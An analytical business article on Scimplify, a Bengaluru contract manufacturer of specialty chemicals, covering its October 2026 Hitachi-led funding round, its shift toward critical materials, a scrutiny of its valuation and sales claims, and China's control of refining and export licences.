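# Scimplify's $25 million funding round and the use of AI to produce critical materials

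## Scimplify's business and the materials it makes

Scimplify, a company in Bengaluru, India, makes specialty chemicals and advanced materials. In October 2026 it raised $25 million in a round led by Hitachi Ventures, the venture capital arm of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. According to VCCircle's *Accel-backed Scimplify snags funding from Hitachi’s VC arm* (2026), the company plans to spend the money on its technical and manufacturing capabilities, focusing on purifying and processing rare earths and critical metals, and on chemicals for semiconductors and batteries.

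Other companies make most of Scimplify's products in their factories. Scimplify's staff work out how to make a chemical, choose a factory, check the product and sell it to the customer. This is a form of contract manufacturing, which means making a product to order in a factory that the seller or customer may not own.

Factories make specialty chemicals in modest volumes for particular uses, and customers buy them for their performance or purity. Examples include fragrance compounds and the intermediates from which drug makers build active ingredients. Bulk chemicals such as sulphuric acid sell by the shipload, mainly on price. The German producer Lanxess, whose Saltigo business makes specialty chemicals to order, makes the same distinction in *Custom manufacturing for specialty chemicals*, describing a business where innovation and performance matter more than volume alone.

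### Critical materials

"Critical material" is a government policy term, so a substance can enter or leave the category without any change in its chemistry. Under the US Department of Energy's two tests, set out in Idaho National Laboratory's *Critical Materials*, a material must matter to energy and defence technology, and its supply must be at risk. The department's *DOE Explains...Critical Materials* gives natural disasters, sudden jumps in demand and foreign export restrictions as examples of that risk. Iron passes the first test but fails the second because many countries mine it.

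Gallium, which is used in LED bulbs and phone chips, passes both tests. Companies seldom mine it directly. They recover it as a by-product of making aluminium, so a higher gallium price alone does little to increase supply. The department counts 20 critical materials for energy. Other governments keep their own lists. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Scimplify raises $25M to speed up critical materials production with AI* that tungsten and the rare earths used in magnets are strategic raw materials under European Union law.

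The materials Scimplify is now pursuing pose quite different manufacturing problems. Neodymium, which is used in the strong magnets of wind turbines and electric cars, is one of the rare earths, a group of 17 chemically similar metallic elements. Rare earths occur together in their ores, and their similarity makes separating them the most difficult step in making high-purity oxides, according to Ames National Laboratory's *CMI partner scales new extractant for REE separation trials*. A producer must then turn the oxide into metal.

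Tungsten, a critical metal that is not a rare earth, is difficult to produce in large part because it has the highest melting point of any metal. This makes it useful for cutting tools but impractical to melt and cast like steel. Instead, producers purify a tungsten compound in solution, reduce it to metal powder with hydrogen, then press and heat the powder.

Manufacturers make indium phosphide, a semiconductor material, by combining indium with phosphorus and growing the compound as a single crystal. They then slice the crystal into wafers for the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Customers need the crystal to be nearly flawless as well as pure, and minute traces of the wrong element can change how the finished device behaves. Experience with one of these materials only partly carries over to the others, and a factory equipped for drug intermediates may not have the right equipment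 for any of them.

### From drug intermediates to advanced materials

In Forbes India's *Scimplifying the Business of Chemicals* (2025), co-founder Sachin Santhosh traces the company to a 2022 conversation in the United States with a pharmaceutical executive who urgently needed a particular intermediate. Both men knew a factory in Hyderabad that could make it, but the executive doubted whether the factory could maintain quality, reach commercial volume and keep delivering. Santhosh said the problem was "trust and scalability" rather than supply.

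Santhosh started Scimplify with Salil Srivastava and Dheeraj Dhingra in mid-2023 (Forbes India puts it in September). He had studied materials science at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and worked in investment banking at Credit Suisse. According to Kariappa's *Chemistry of Systematic Scaling* (2026), he then spent nearly eight years at young companies learning how founders sell and raise money. Srivastava had worked at ITC, a large Indian conglomerate, and at Zetwerk, where he built a chemicals business to $20 million in revenue. Zetwerk takes orders for industrial goods and has outside factories make them, a model clearly similar to Scimplify's. VCCircle also lists OfBusiness, which supplies raw materials to smaller firms, among the founders' earlier employers. A photo caption in the VCCircle article names a fourth founder, Hersh Manek, whom the text doesn't mention.

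Scimplify's early products had little to do with critical materials. In August 2024 the Indian business outlet Inc42 described Scimplify as working in farm chemicals, active drug ingredients, and flavours and fragrances. By March 2025 the list in Chemical Weekly's *Speciality chemicals start-up, Scimplify, gets additional funding support of $40-mn* (2025) also included industrial chemicals, food and cosmetics, but not semiconductors or rare earths. Those were also missing from the year's plans that Srivastava set out that June in Indian Chemical News' *Our ambition is to take molecules from India to the world* (2025), which covered complex drug intermediates, farm-chemical ingredients, personal care and food.

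Sixteen months later Radhika Ananth, who heads Hitachi Ventures in India, said that advanced materials for semiconductors, batteries and critical minerals made up over 40% of Scimplify's portfolio. In Stanciuc's article, Santhosh says that energy, electronics and defence bring in 45% to 50% of revenue, up from less than 15% a year earlier. These percentages measure different things, since a portfolio is a range of products and a defence company can buy an ordinary coating additive. Still, both suggest that the business has changed very quickly and that Scimplify has a short record in the lines for which it has just raised money.

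Its scientific staff was also small, at least until recently. Kariappa put the company's workforce at 260 in early 2026, and a few months earlier Forbes India counted just over 15 scientists on the in-house research team. By October 2026 the company claimed more than 1,000 customers. Unless the team has grown a great deal, it cannot have developed a new process for each customer, and much of the business presumably consists of known chemicals from factories that could already make them.

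### Idle factories and short supplies

Inc42 lists both contract research and commercial manufacturing among Scimplify's services, so some customers presumably pay for development work alone. The company probably earns more from selling the chemicals. It charges for delivered material and keeps what remains after paying for the factory's work, raw materials, testing, freight and its own laboratories. Its margin therefore grows when a process wastes less raw material, or when a factory charges less because its reactors would otherwise be idle.

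The founders' case depends on there being many such factories. Srivastava told Indian Chemical News that India has close to 10,000 chemical plants, many running below capacity, and that using them better could double the country's specialty chemical output of about $50 billion without new construction. He attributed the unused capacity to too little demand reaching the plants and too little research capability to take on unfamiliar products. Santhosh said in Chemical Weekly that manufacturers spent millions on plants that can make only a handful of compounds, so when orders for those compounds fall, the plants sit idle while buyers elsewhere go short of other products.

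According to Zerodha's *India’s Specialty Chemicals Industry Explained*, India sold mostly bulk chemicals until the last decade or so, and moved into specialty chemicals partly because China closed many polluting factories and foreign buyers sought other suppliers. Small and mid-sized Indian plants with years of experience in a narrow range of reactions had the skill to serve those buyers, but often lacked the sales offices, research staff or quality records that multinationals expect.

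This description of the trade is believable, and Ananth repeats nearly every point. But she has invested in the company, the founders are selling its services, and neither Srivastava nor Santhosh backs the argument with a survey of how much capacity is idle or what kind it is. The kind matters because an empty reactor in a pesticide plant is useful to a buyer of pesticide intermediates but not to a buyer of neodymium oxide, who needs a long train of separation equipment that the plant never had. The doubling that Srivastava describes would happen only if the idle equipment suited the missing products, and the fit looks weakest in the advanced materials Scimplify is moving towards.

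### One order, step by step

VCCircle describes Scimplify's typical client as an innovator that has proved a material in the laboratory but has no reliable path to production. For example, an American battery company might have invented an electrolyte additive, a compound that makes up a few per cent of the liquid in a cell and lengthens the cell's life. Its chemists might have made 50 grams, while the company wants 500 kilograms a month.

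The battery company first writes a specification, and Scimplify's chemists question it. The draft might specify 99.9% purity and at most 20 parts per million of water, without saying what else the remaining 0.1% may contain. A trace of chloride could do more damage than a much larger amount of leftover solvent, but if nobody measured chloride in the 50 grams that worked, the right limit is still unknown. Mistakes in the specification are easy to correct at this stage but also easy to miss, and they tend to show up months later, when a batch meets every listed requirement but fails in the cell.

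Scimplify's chemists next choose a route, the sequence of reactions that leads from chemicals on the market to the additive. Accel's *Scimplify*, a profile on the investor's website, lists this "route scouting" among the company's services and credits it with more than 25 types of reaction. Shorter routes tend to yield more. If every reaction turns 90% of its input into the wanted product, three reactions yield 0.9³, or 73%, of the theoretical maximum, and six yield only 53%. But the shortest route may need a dangerous reagent that few plants have a permit to handle, or it may start from a compound that only Chinese factories sell, which would leave the customer dependent on China one step further up the supply chain.

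Chemists then try the route in laboratory glassware, varying temperature and concentration and measuring how much heat each reaction gives off. They also develop the tests that will later be used to decide whether a batch passes. A good result may not be repeatable, often because a new drum of raw material contains something the old one did not. Santhosh told Projects Today (2025) that Scimplify does some of this work in its own laboratories and some in outside ones. Outside laboratories widen the range of chemistry the company can offer, but add another handover.

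Once it has a working recipe, Scimplify looks for a factory with help from SciNode, its AI platform. The choice depends on the reactor's lining, how cold the plant can run the reactor, whether workers can dry and pack the product without letting in moist air, and what the permits allow. It also depends on what the plant made last, because residue from an earlier product can ruin a battery chemical at levels a pesticide customer would never notice. The customer also has to accept that a company it did not choose will learn how to make its invention.

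The next step is technology transfer, in which the process is handed to the plant that will run it. Scimplify's engineers supply the batch instructions, raw material specifications, safety limits and test methods, and the plant's operators adapt them to their own equipment. The details that get lost are usually things the laboratory chemist did without writing them down, such as waiting for a haze to clear before adding the next ingredient. Ames National Laboratory reported a related transaction in rare earths, in which Marshallton Research Laboratories, a North Carolina maker of organic chemicals, licensed a separation technology from scientists at two US national laboratories. A manufacturer's staff still have to learn to run a process after the company has licensed the right to use it.

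The plant now makes a pilot batch, which is larger than any laboratory batch but smaller than full production. This is the critical step in scale-up, the work of adapting a laboratory process to production equipment. A 1,000-litre vessel with the same proportions as a 1-litre flask is ten times as wide and ten times as tall. It holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much wall, so each litre has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. A reaction that only warmed the flask can therefore overheat the vessel, producing more by-products or, at worst, running out of control. The usual remedy is to add an ingredient more slowly, but this can create new impurities by giving side reactions more time. The plant's operators run the batch, and Scimplify's engineers have to explain any unexpected results.

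If the pilot batch passes its tests, the battery company begins customer qualification, in which it tests samples and batches itself before accepting the material for regular use. It builds cells with the additive and charges and discharges them for weeks or months. It will probably want several consecutive batches to check that they match, and it may send inspectors to the factory. Scimplify can answer questions and replace samples, but it can do little to speed up the testing because cells take time to age. Approval can therefore come many months after the first delivery.

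Qualification also limits an advantage that Scimplify advertises. Chemical Weekly reports the company's claim that it can "rapidly pivot" between chemical processes while competitors remain tied to fixed assets. That may be true for a new order. But once a demanding buyer has approved an additive from one factory, moving production to another usually means testing again, so Scimplify is tied to the first plant almost as firmly as if it owned it.

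During regular supply, the factory produces the material every month, Scimplify checks and ships it, and the battery company pays Scimplify. The pharmaceutical executive's doubt about Hyderabad applies to this stage. Quality can drift as operators change or a raw material supplier lowers its standards. A factory that took Scimplify's orders when its reactors were empty may put a bigger client first once they are full. Scimplify cannot instruct another company's staff, so it has to keep its place with the factory through contracts and steady orders.

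### Marketplaces, plant owners and discoverers

Although Srivastava has spoken of a "proprietary matchmaking platform", Santhosh told Kariappa that Scimplify takes responsibility from chemical development through to delivery and quality for the end customer. If it honours that, it must have the chemists to find the cause of a bad batch and the money to replace the material. In a chemical marketplace, which takes a fee for introducing buyers to sellers, the buyer would have to take up a bad batch with the seller.

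Companies that discover materials work at an earlier stage than Scimplify. Orbital Industries raised $50 million in May 2026 to design advanced materials with AI (Kahn, 2026, *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*). It mainly looks for substances with a desired property, while Scimplify's customers generally know which substance they want and need a way to make it by the tonne. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, since Scimplify also develops custom molecules, according to Briter's directory entry *Scimplify*. But an AI system's success at one task is poor evidence that it would succeed at the other.

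Scimplify's closest rivals are manufacturers that do the same contract work in their own plants. Thermo Fisher's *Custom chemicals* presents in-house production as the company's main advantage. It lists two production laboratories at Heysham in England, quantities from grams to hundreds of kilograms, production methods for over 8,000 products, and an on-site instrument for measuring the heat of a reaction before scale-up. The chemist who develops a process there can watch it run. But the owner must keep its equipment busy, a burden Scimplify set out to avoid. "We don't build factories, we onboard them," Srivastava said in June 2025.

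About 90% of Scimplify's manufacturing is in India, according to Stanciuc. The company now plans to build its own processing facilities in the United States while qualifying American partners to take on technology transfer and pilot batches. One reason to build is that its network of idle organic-chemical plants probably has little of the equipment needed for rare earths and critical metals.

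## The October 2026 funding round and the company's accounts

Scimplify raised the $25 million in its October 2026 round entirely by selling new shares. Stanciuc, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says the company has set aside $7.5 million of the money for the United States and will extend its manufacturing network there and to Japan over the next year. None of the new capacity is going to Europe, although two of Scimplify's customers, Henkel and BASF, are German.

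Hitachi Ventures led the round. Three industrial companies invested for the first time: Henkel, which makes adhesives and household products; Teknor Apex, an American producer of plastic compounds; and a Japanese chemical company that VCCircle does not name. Existing shareholders Accel, Bertelsmann India Investments, Omnivore and 3one4 Capital invested again.

Bipsiq's *Scimplify Raises $25 Million in Strategic Funding Led by Hitachi Ventures* (2026) describes the American plans as mainly for critical materials used in semiconductors, defence, energy and AI infrastructure. The $7.5 million for these plans could pay for a laboratory and some pilot equipment, but a commercial plant for separating rare earths commonly costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The other $17.5 million has to cover Japan and the company's other plans, which according to VCCircle include research facilities,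 more partner factories and further work on SciNode. The company has given no amounts for these.

### Where the money came from

Before the announcement, Venture Intelligence, an Indian firm that tracks private investment, reported a smaller round of Rs 181 crore, or about $19 million (a crore is 10 million rupees), in *Speciality chemicals maker Scimplify to raise Rs.181-Cr led by Hitachi Ventures*. It listed Hitachi Ventures and the four existing shareholders, but not Henkel, Teknor Apex or a Japanese chemical company. VCCircle converted the full $25 million to about Rs 238 crore. Together, the three industrial companies probably invested the difference of Rs 57 crore, or about $6 million.

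Venture Intelligence also gives the stakes that investors would hold after the smaller deal. 3one4 Capital would have 15.54%, Accel 13.84%, Omnivore 12.14% and Bertelsmann 10.26%, together just over half the company. Hitachi Ventures would have 3.28%. At the unconfirmed $250 million valuation that Stanciuc reports, Hitachi's stake would cost about $8 million. Hitachi would then have supplied roughly a third of the $25 million, and the four existing shareholders about $11 million.

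The split affects how reliable the valuation is. Existing shareholders gain on paper when a new round sets a high share price, whereas a newcomer would rather pay less. Hitachi's willingness to pay is therefore better evidence of the company's worth than Accel's. However, Hitachi's investment was fairly small, and it came from the investment arm of a very large conglomerate.

### Earlier rounds

Scimplify had raised money three times before. Briter lists the amounts, and the valuations come from press reports.

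| Round | Date | Amount announced | Valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2023 | $3.7 million | Not reported |
| Series A | Mid-2024 | $9.5 million | About $39 million |
| Series B | March 2025 | $40 million | $150 million |
| Series C | October 2026 | $25 million | $250 million (unconfirmed) |

The Series A figure does not match the company's filing with India's Registrar of Companies. According to Manchanada in *Scimplify scoops up $7 Mn in Series A led by Omnivore*, the filing shows that the board approved 17,514 new shares at Rs 33,676 each, for a total of Rs 59 crore, or about $7 million. Omnivore invested Rs 24.7 crore, Bertelsmann Rs 14.82 crore, 3one4 Rs 13.56 crore and the venture firm Beenext Rs 5.6 crore.

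A loan might explain the other $2.5 million. Venture Intelligence's *Speciality chemicals maker Scimplify raises $40-M led by Accel, Bertelsmann* lists Alteria Capital and InnoVen Capital among the company's early funders, and both firms mainly lend to start-ups. Young companies often announce loans and share sales as one sum because the total is more impressive. Scimplify could also have issued a second batch of shares after the filing that Manchanada saw.

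This uncertainty also affects the total. Chemical Weekly reported that the company had raised $54 million by March 2025, including the $40 million Series B and $13.5 million before it. Adding $25 million gives $79 million, close to the $80 million reported in Evertiq's *Indian advanced materials startup Scimplify raises $25 million* (2026), which cites the newspaper Businessline. The four rounds Briter lists add up to $78.2 million. Stanciuc and Bipsiq both describe the $80 million as equity, but if $2.5 million of the Series A was a loan, the company has sold about $76 million of shares. The discrepancy is small, and most of it is probably due to rounding.

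### What the valuation implies

The $250 million is a post-money valuation, the value put on a company after an investment, including the new money. Stanciuc attributes the figure to a person familiar with the deal, and Scimplify would not confirm it.

At that $250 million valuation, the new shares make up 10% of the company, which was worth $225 million before the investment. The March 2025 round valued it at $150 million post-money, so investors in that round had gained about 50% in 19 months (225 ÷ 150 = 1.5), assuming the company issued few other shares in between. Using $250 million instead would overstate the gain at 67%, because that figure includes the new investors' cash.

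A buyer would not necessarily pay $250 million for the whole company, either. A valuation of this kind is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, which assumes that all shares are worth the same. The Series A investors received preference shares, according to Manchanada, and investors in later rounds usually do too. Holders of preference shares normally get their money back first if the company is sold for a low price, so their shares are worth more than the founders' ordinary shares.

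Scimplify had hoped to raise more money at a higher valuation. In October 2025, *Scimplify to tap $100 mn for overseas push* (Ramasubramanian, 2025) cited two unnamed people who said the company was in advanced talks to raise $70 million to $100 million, at a valuation that could be more than double the previous $150 million. Telecomlive's later report, *Manufacturing startup Scimplify in talks to raise $30-40 million from Hitachi Ventures*, described a round of $30 million to $40 million from a group of Japanese investors, at a valuation of about $300 million. Scimplify eventually raised $25 million, reportedly at a valuation of $250 million.

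Investors were probably less enthusiastic than the company had expected, since the amount raised and the price of the shares both fell. A company may raise less than it planned because it needs less or because its founders want to keep a larger share, but neither is an obvious reason to accept a lower price. Every number in this history except the $25 million comes from anonymous sources.

The valuation looks low relative to the sales that Scimplify claims. Santhosh said that the company's annualised run rate was about $200 million, triple that of a year earlier, which implies about $67 million in October 2025. Investors valued the company at 1.25 times its run rate, down from 2.25 times in October 2025, when its latest valuation was $150 million. They may doubt that sales will stay at the new level, or expect Scimplify to keep only a small part of each sale as profit.

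### What the sales claims add up to

An annualised run rate is sales over a recent period scaled up to a full year. Scimplify has not said which period it used. If it multiplied one quarter's sales by four, those sales were about $50 million, and a one-off $5 million order would add $20 million to the run rate. If it multiplied one month's sales by twelve, the same order would add $60 million.

Even without such an order, a run rate overstates the past year's sales whenever a company is growing. Suppose Scimplify's sales grew steadily, at a pace that triples them every year, and reached an annual rate of $200 million in October 2026. Sales over the preceding twelve months would then have been

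$200 million × (1 − 1/3) ÷ ln 3 ≈ $121 million.

The $250 million valuation is about twice the past year's sales. Either ratio is valid, but a comparison with another company should use the same ratio for both companies.

Stanciuc reports that Santhosh also said sales in the United States had risen sixfold to about $60 million. If that figure and his percentages for energy, electronics and defence (45% to 50%, up from under 15%) refer to the same run rate, the rest of the business can be calculated by subtraction.

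| Annualised sales | October 2025 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | About $67 million | About $200 million | 3 times |
| United States | About $10 million | About $60 million | 6 times |
| Other countries | About $57 million | About $140 million | About 2.5 times |
| Energy, electronics and defence | Under $10 million | $90–100 million | More than 9 times |
| All other sectors | Over $57 million | $100–110 million | Less than 2 times |

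The company's total run rate rose by about $133 million. Energy, electronics and defence supplied at least $80 million of that ($90 million minus $10 million), or 60%. Their share could be as high as 75% if they now bring in half of sales and brought in almost nothing a year ago. The 60% figure would hold even if the $200 million were wrong, because it depends only on sales tripling and the sectors' share of them rising from 15% to 45%: (3 × 0.45 − 0.15) ÷ 2 = 60%.

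Although American sales rose sixfold, they accounted for about $50 million of the $133 million in total growth, or a little over a third. Even if every American customer were in energy, electronics or defence, at least $30 million of sales to those sectors would have to come from other countries, quite possibly Japan, where several of the company's named customers are based.

Sales in "all other sectors", which include drug, farm and consumer chemicals, less than doubled. That would be very good growth for most chemical companies, but it is much slower than the headline tripling. Investors who paid for the tripling are mostly paying for sales to energy, electronics and defence customers, and the figures do not show how many of those sales involve critical materials.

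Higher prices may also account for some of the growth. Several critical materials have become much more expensive as China has tightened its export controls, so a supplier could report a large rise in revenue while shipping the same weight of material. Scimplify has not published the weight of material it ships.

### More customers, larger orders

According to VCCircle, Scimplify had about 600 customers in 16 countries at the time of its March 2025 round and now has more than 1,000 in 40 countries. Bipsiq reported more than 30 countries the same week. At a run rate of $200 million, the average customer buys about $200,000 of chemicals a year.

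The average customer spent much less in March 2025. If revenue grew at the same steady pace from then until October 2026, the run rate in March 2025 was perhaps $35 million to $40 million, or around $60,000 per customer. So the average customer's spending has roughly tripled in 19 months, while the number of customers has risen by about two thirds. This growth is encouraging if many buyers have moved from samples to regular supply, because it would mean their own tests went well. It is riskier if a few very large accounts have raised the average. The company has not disclosed how much its largest customers buy.

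The number of partner factories has also grown, from more than 200 in Chemical Weekly's account to more than 500 in Bipsiq's. Sales of $200 million, divided evenly, would bring each factory less than $400,000 a year before Scimplify takes its margin. The real distribution is certainly uneven, and many of the 500 may have no current order. But Scimplify is probably a minor client for a typical plant, which gives it less bargaining power when the plant is busy.

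VCCircle names ten current customers: Henkel, BASF, Holcim, Coromandel, Dr Reddy's, Mankind Pharma, Coherent, TDK, Sanyo and Marubeni. Dr Reddy's and Mankind are Indian drug makers, Coromandel sells fertilisers and pesticides, and Holcim makes cement. Coherent, an American manufacturer of lasers and optical components, and TDK, a Japanese producer of electronic parts, are the clearest fit for the advanced materials that Scimplify now emphasises. Marubeni is a trading house that may resell what it buys. The list does not show which companies buy regularly, and a multinational can count as a customer after a single trial order.

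### Two years of accounts

Cocreate Global Technologies Pvt. Ltd. operates under the name Scimplify. Venture Intelligence has published two figures from the company's results for each of its first two financial years, which end in March in India. "Operating income" in these summaries means revenue from the main business, before any costs.

| Year to March | Revenue | Net loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
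|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About Rs 18 crore | About Rs 2 crore | About 11% |
| 2025 | About Rs 200 crore | About Rs 25 crore | About 12.5% |

At the exchange rate of March 2025, the second year's revenue was about $23 million and the loss about $3 million. Revenue had grown elevenfold, although the first year was short because the founders started the company in mid-2023. The loss rose from 11% to 12.5% of revenue. The figures are rounded so heavily that this change may not be real, but there is no sign that the company was getting closer to profit.

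Venture Intelligence does not describe these figures as audited, and it gives no gross margin, debt or cash flow. None of Stanciuc, VCCircle and Evertiq gives a revenue figure from audited accounts for the year to March 2026, so the only support for the $200 million run rate is Santhosh's statement.

The older accounts are at least consistent with Santhosh's claim. Revenue of $23 million in the year to March 2025 corresponds to the annual rate of sales around the middle of that year, in October 2024. Tripling it gives about $69 million for October 2025, close to the $67 million his claim implies, and tripling it again gives about $207 million for October 2026. A founder inventing numbers could have chosen ones that lay on a smooth curve, but this curve starts from the company's reported results and reaches $200 million without a sudden jump.

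By the same reasoning, if sales were tripling each year, accounts for the year to March 2026 should show revenue of about $70 million, or a little over Rs 600 crore. Indian private companies normally have to file their accounts within about seven months of the year end, so these should become available around the time of the funding round or soon after. Revenue of Rs 600 crore would support the claimed run rate for October 2025, but would not show whether sales later tripled. If revenue were only Rs 300 crore, both claims would be hard to believe.

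### Why sales can flatter a company without factories

Suppose a customer pays Scimplify $100 for a chemical, and Scimplify pays $80 for the raw materials and the partner factory's work. If Scimplify controls the material before the customer receives it, international accounting rules allow it to record the whole $100 as revenue. A marketplace that introduced the buyer to the factory and charged a $20 fee would record only $20. Either company would have $20 left to pay for scientists, offices and freight.

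Scimplify is probably right to record the full price, because it takes responsibility for quality and delivery, though it passes most of the $100 on to others. A manufacturer with its own plant also pays for raw materials, but it makes the product with its own operators and equipment, so more of its $100 in sales usually stays in the business. A dollar of Scimplify's revenue is therefore likely to be worth less to investors than a dollar of that manufacturer's, even if both sell the same molecule.

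How much less depends on the gross margin, the share of the price left after the direct cost of the goods. At a gross margin of 20%, a $200 million run rate leaves $40 million a year, and the reported valuation is about six times that. At 10% it leaves $20 million, and the valuation is more than twelve times that. Critical metals could lower the margin, because the metal makes up much of the price and a supplier can rarely charge a large mark-up on something with a known market value. Difficult purification could raise it. Without knowing the margin, an outsider cannot tell whether the change in Scimplify's customers has made the business better as well as bigger.

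Natural comparisons would be Zetwerk, where Srivastava worked before, and Mstack, which also sells specialty chemicals made in partner plants. But comparing margins requires the same line item from each company's accounts, and Scimplify's is missing from the published summaries. Net losses would be a poor substitute because Zetwerk is far larger and sells mostly fabricated metal and other industrial goods, so a difference could reflect its products, borrowing or age as easily as the cost of using outside factories.

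VCCircle lists Zetwerk's founders, Amrit Acharya and Srinath Ramakkrushnan, as shareholders in Scimplify, so they evidently think well of Scimplify's model. It also lists Ashish Mohapatra and Ruchi Kalra of OfBusiness, the raw materials supplier. All four know from experience how hard it is to make money by selling other factories' output. Scimplify's direct Indian competitors had raised much less by August 2024, when Manchanada reported that Atomgrid had raised $1.2 million in its seed round and Covvalent $4.3 million.

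Rapid growth uses up cash, even on profitable sales. If Scimplify pays its factories a month before its customers pay, then at a $200 million run rate and a 20% gross margin it has about $13 million tied up at any time. A two-month gap would tie up $27 million, more than the whole new round. If losses were still 12.5% of sales, as in 2025, the company would also lose $25 million a year at that run rate, although the ratio may well have improved as the business grew. The company's stated plans for the money include neither purpose, and lenders could cover part of the gap. But a good deal of the $17.5 million not meant for America may go toward financing existing orders.

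### Customers as shareholders

Stanciuc describes both Henkel and Teknor Apex as customers. Their investment is useful evidence because a customer, unlike a venture capital firm, has tested the deliveries and knows how many arrived late. A company that had received a series of bad batches would be unlikely to buy shares in the supplier. At the least, then, two experienced buyers of chemicals found Scimplify's work acceptable and want the company to survive.

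The amounts are weaker evidence of how much the three industrial companies intend to buy. If they invested about $6 million between them, the average is $2 million each. Henkel has annual sales of about €20 billion, so $2 million would be a cheap way to learn about a new supplier, get early notice of its plans and perhaps get priority when material is short. Henkel would have reason to invest even if it expected to buy very little.

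These two customers are also weak evidence of demand for critical materials in particular. Henkel makes adhesives and heat-conducting pastes for electronics, but it mostly buys organic chemicals, as does Teknor Apex for its plastics. Their experience with Scimplify probably comes from the kind of chemistry it has done since it started. Neither investor has said it bought purified rare earths or tungsten.

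Ananth of Hitachi Ventures told VCCircle that semiconductors, batteries and critical minerals are "central to Hitachi's own businesses", so the group could become an important buyer. But Hitachi is not among the ten named customers, and its venture arm's investment does not commit the group's factories to order anything from Scimplify.

According to Bipsiq, Scimplify expects Teknor Apex, already a shareholder and customer, to become a supplier too, as its manufacturing partner in the United States. Teknor Apex already has American plants and staff, and as a shareholder it has a reason to give Scimplify's orders some priority. But the two companies would then be paying each other, which would make Scimplify's sales to Teknor Apex weaker evidence of independent demand. The accounts might not show those sales separately, because disclosure rules for dealings with shareholders generally apply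 to those with significant influence, usually presumed from a holding of 20% or more.

A long-term purchase contract would be much stronger evidence of demand than a small shareholding. Under the strictest kind, called take-or-pay, the customer must pay for a minimum quantity each year whether or not it collects the material. Lenders often want such contracts before they finance a processing plant, because the plant takes many years to recover its cost. Scimplify has announced no such contract with Henkel, Teknor Apex or Hitachi.

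## Reliance on China: evidence from trade, prices and export rules

Scimplify's critical materials business depends on buyers wanting supplies from outside China. Mining figures alone understate how much those buyers rely on China. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium) but refined 91% of them, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). China also made 94% of sintered permanent magnets, which are formed by pressing and heating powder.

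| Material | China's share of mining | China's share of later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet rare earths (2024) | 60% | 91% of refining |
| Tungsten (2025) | 79% | Probably above 79% of refining |
| Gallium (2024) | By-product, no mines of its own | About 99% of raw gallium |
| Indium phosphide | Indium is also a by-product | Over 70% of indium, but about 10% of wafers |

The tungsten figure comes from *Tungsten* (Saloum, 2026), a US Geological Survey data sheet that lists China as the source of 67,000 of the 85,000 tonnes mined in 2025. The sheet gives no refining share, but China is also the largest importer of tungsten concentrate, the enriched ore that refiners buy, so it very likely refines more than it mines. The gallium share is the Survey's estimate from a year earlier.

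Wang (2026), in *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers*, puts China's share of indium phosphide wafers at 10%, but this almost certainly counts only Chinese-owned companies. Chen and Mo (2026), in *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout*, give AXT and Japan's Sumitomo Electric a combined market share of almost 80%, and give JX Advanced Metals, also Japanese, about 10%. AXT is American but makes most of its wafers in China and needs a Chinese licence to export them. The Chinese government can therefore hold up much more than a tenth of the world's supply.

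The refining share matters most for Scimplify because the company mines nothing and its customers cannot use ore. A new mine in Australia does little for a magnet maker if the nearest plant able to separate the ore is in China. The IEA expects existing capacity outside China, including planned expansions of it, to meet about half of 2035 demand there for mined magnet rare earths, but only a quarter of demand for refined ones. The refining shortfall is an opportunity for Scimplify, but filling it would be expensive. The agency puts the investment needed at about $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining.

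Across the main energy minerals, the leading country's average share of refining rose from 68% in 2020 to 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*. For rare earths, the share fell slightly because of new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. Refining outside China is therefore possible with government support, but Scimplify will have to compete with producers that already have working plants.

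### How a licence delay cuts supply

Most of China's export controls are licensing rules. A Chinese exporter applies to the Ministry of Commerce and describes the material, the buyer and the intended use. The ministry has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide after it accepts the application as complete. It can ask for more documents before accepting it, and a buyer abroad cannot speed up the process.

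Licensing delays can stop a factory even if the ministry never refuses a licence. Suppose a laser maker uses 1,000 wafers a month and keeps two months' stock. If the first licence takes five months, the factory stands idle for three. Wafers may then arrive at the old rate, but the manager will want to keep more in stock. Raising the stock from two months' supply to six means buying an extra 4,000 wafers while other buyers are trying to do the same.

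Something similar happened with indium phosphide. *The Material Crunch* (Zhou, 2026) describes Announcement No. 10, through which China began requiring export licences for the material in February 2025. AXT received its first export permits in late June. Its indium phosphide sales were only $3.6 million that quarter and more than tripled in the next (Semiconductor Today, *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*).

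The price of a six-inch wafer rose from $1,400 to about $5,000, according to Stanciuc. Chen and Mo report a rise of 250% to $5,000, which implies a starting price of about $1,430. The figures are close enough that both articles probably rely on the same estimate, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

Wafers would have become more expensive even without the controls, though probably not by as much, because AI data centres are raising demand by switching from copper wire to optical fibre for more of their connections. China began approving a new batch of exports in late May 2026, as Han (2026) reports in *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply*. Suppliers were describing some further easing by August, but Liu (2026) still found a severe shortage in *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*. AXT was even rationing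 its customers inside China, who need no export licence, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT’s revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*.

The price of yttrium, a rare earth used in aircraft engines and chipmaking equipment, shows the effect of China's export controls more clearly. In October 2026 it cost $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 elsewhere, according to *FT* (Наумова, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that cites the Financial Times. Strong world demand would raise both prices. A gap of more than 100 times can last only if something stops traders from buying in China and selling abroad, and the export controls do that.

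### Who gains from the wafer shortage

Coherent, one of Scimplify's named customers, is among the companies short of indium phosphide. Its chief executive joined the American delegation to Beijing in May 2026 partly to raise the licence delays, according to Chen and Mo's sources. But Coherent's main response has been to make more wafers itself. It plans to double capacity at its Texas plant in 2026 and more than double it again by the end of 2027.

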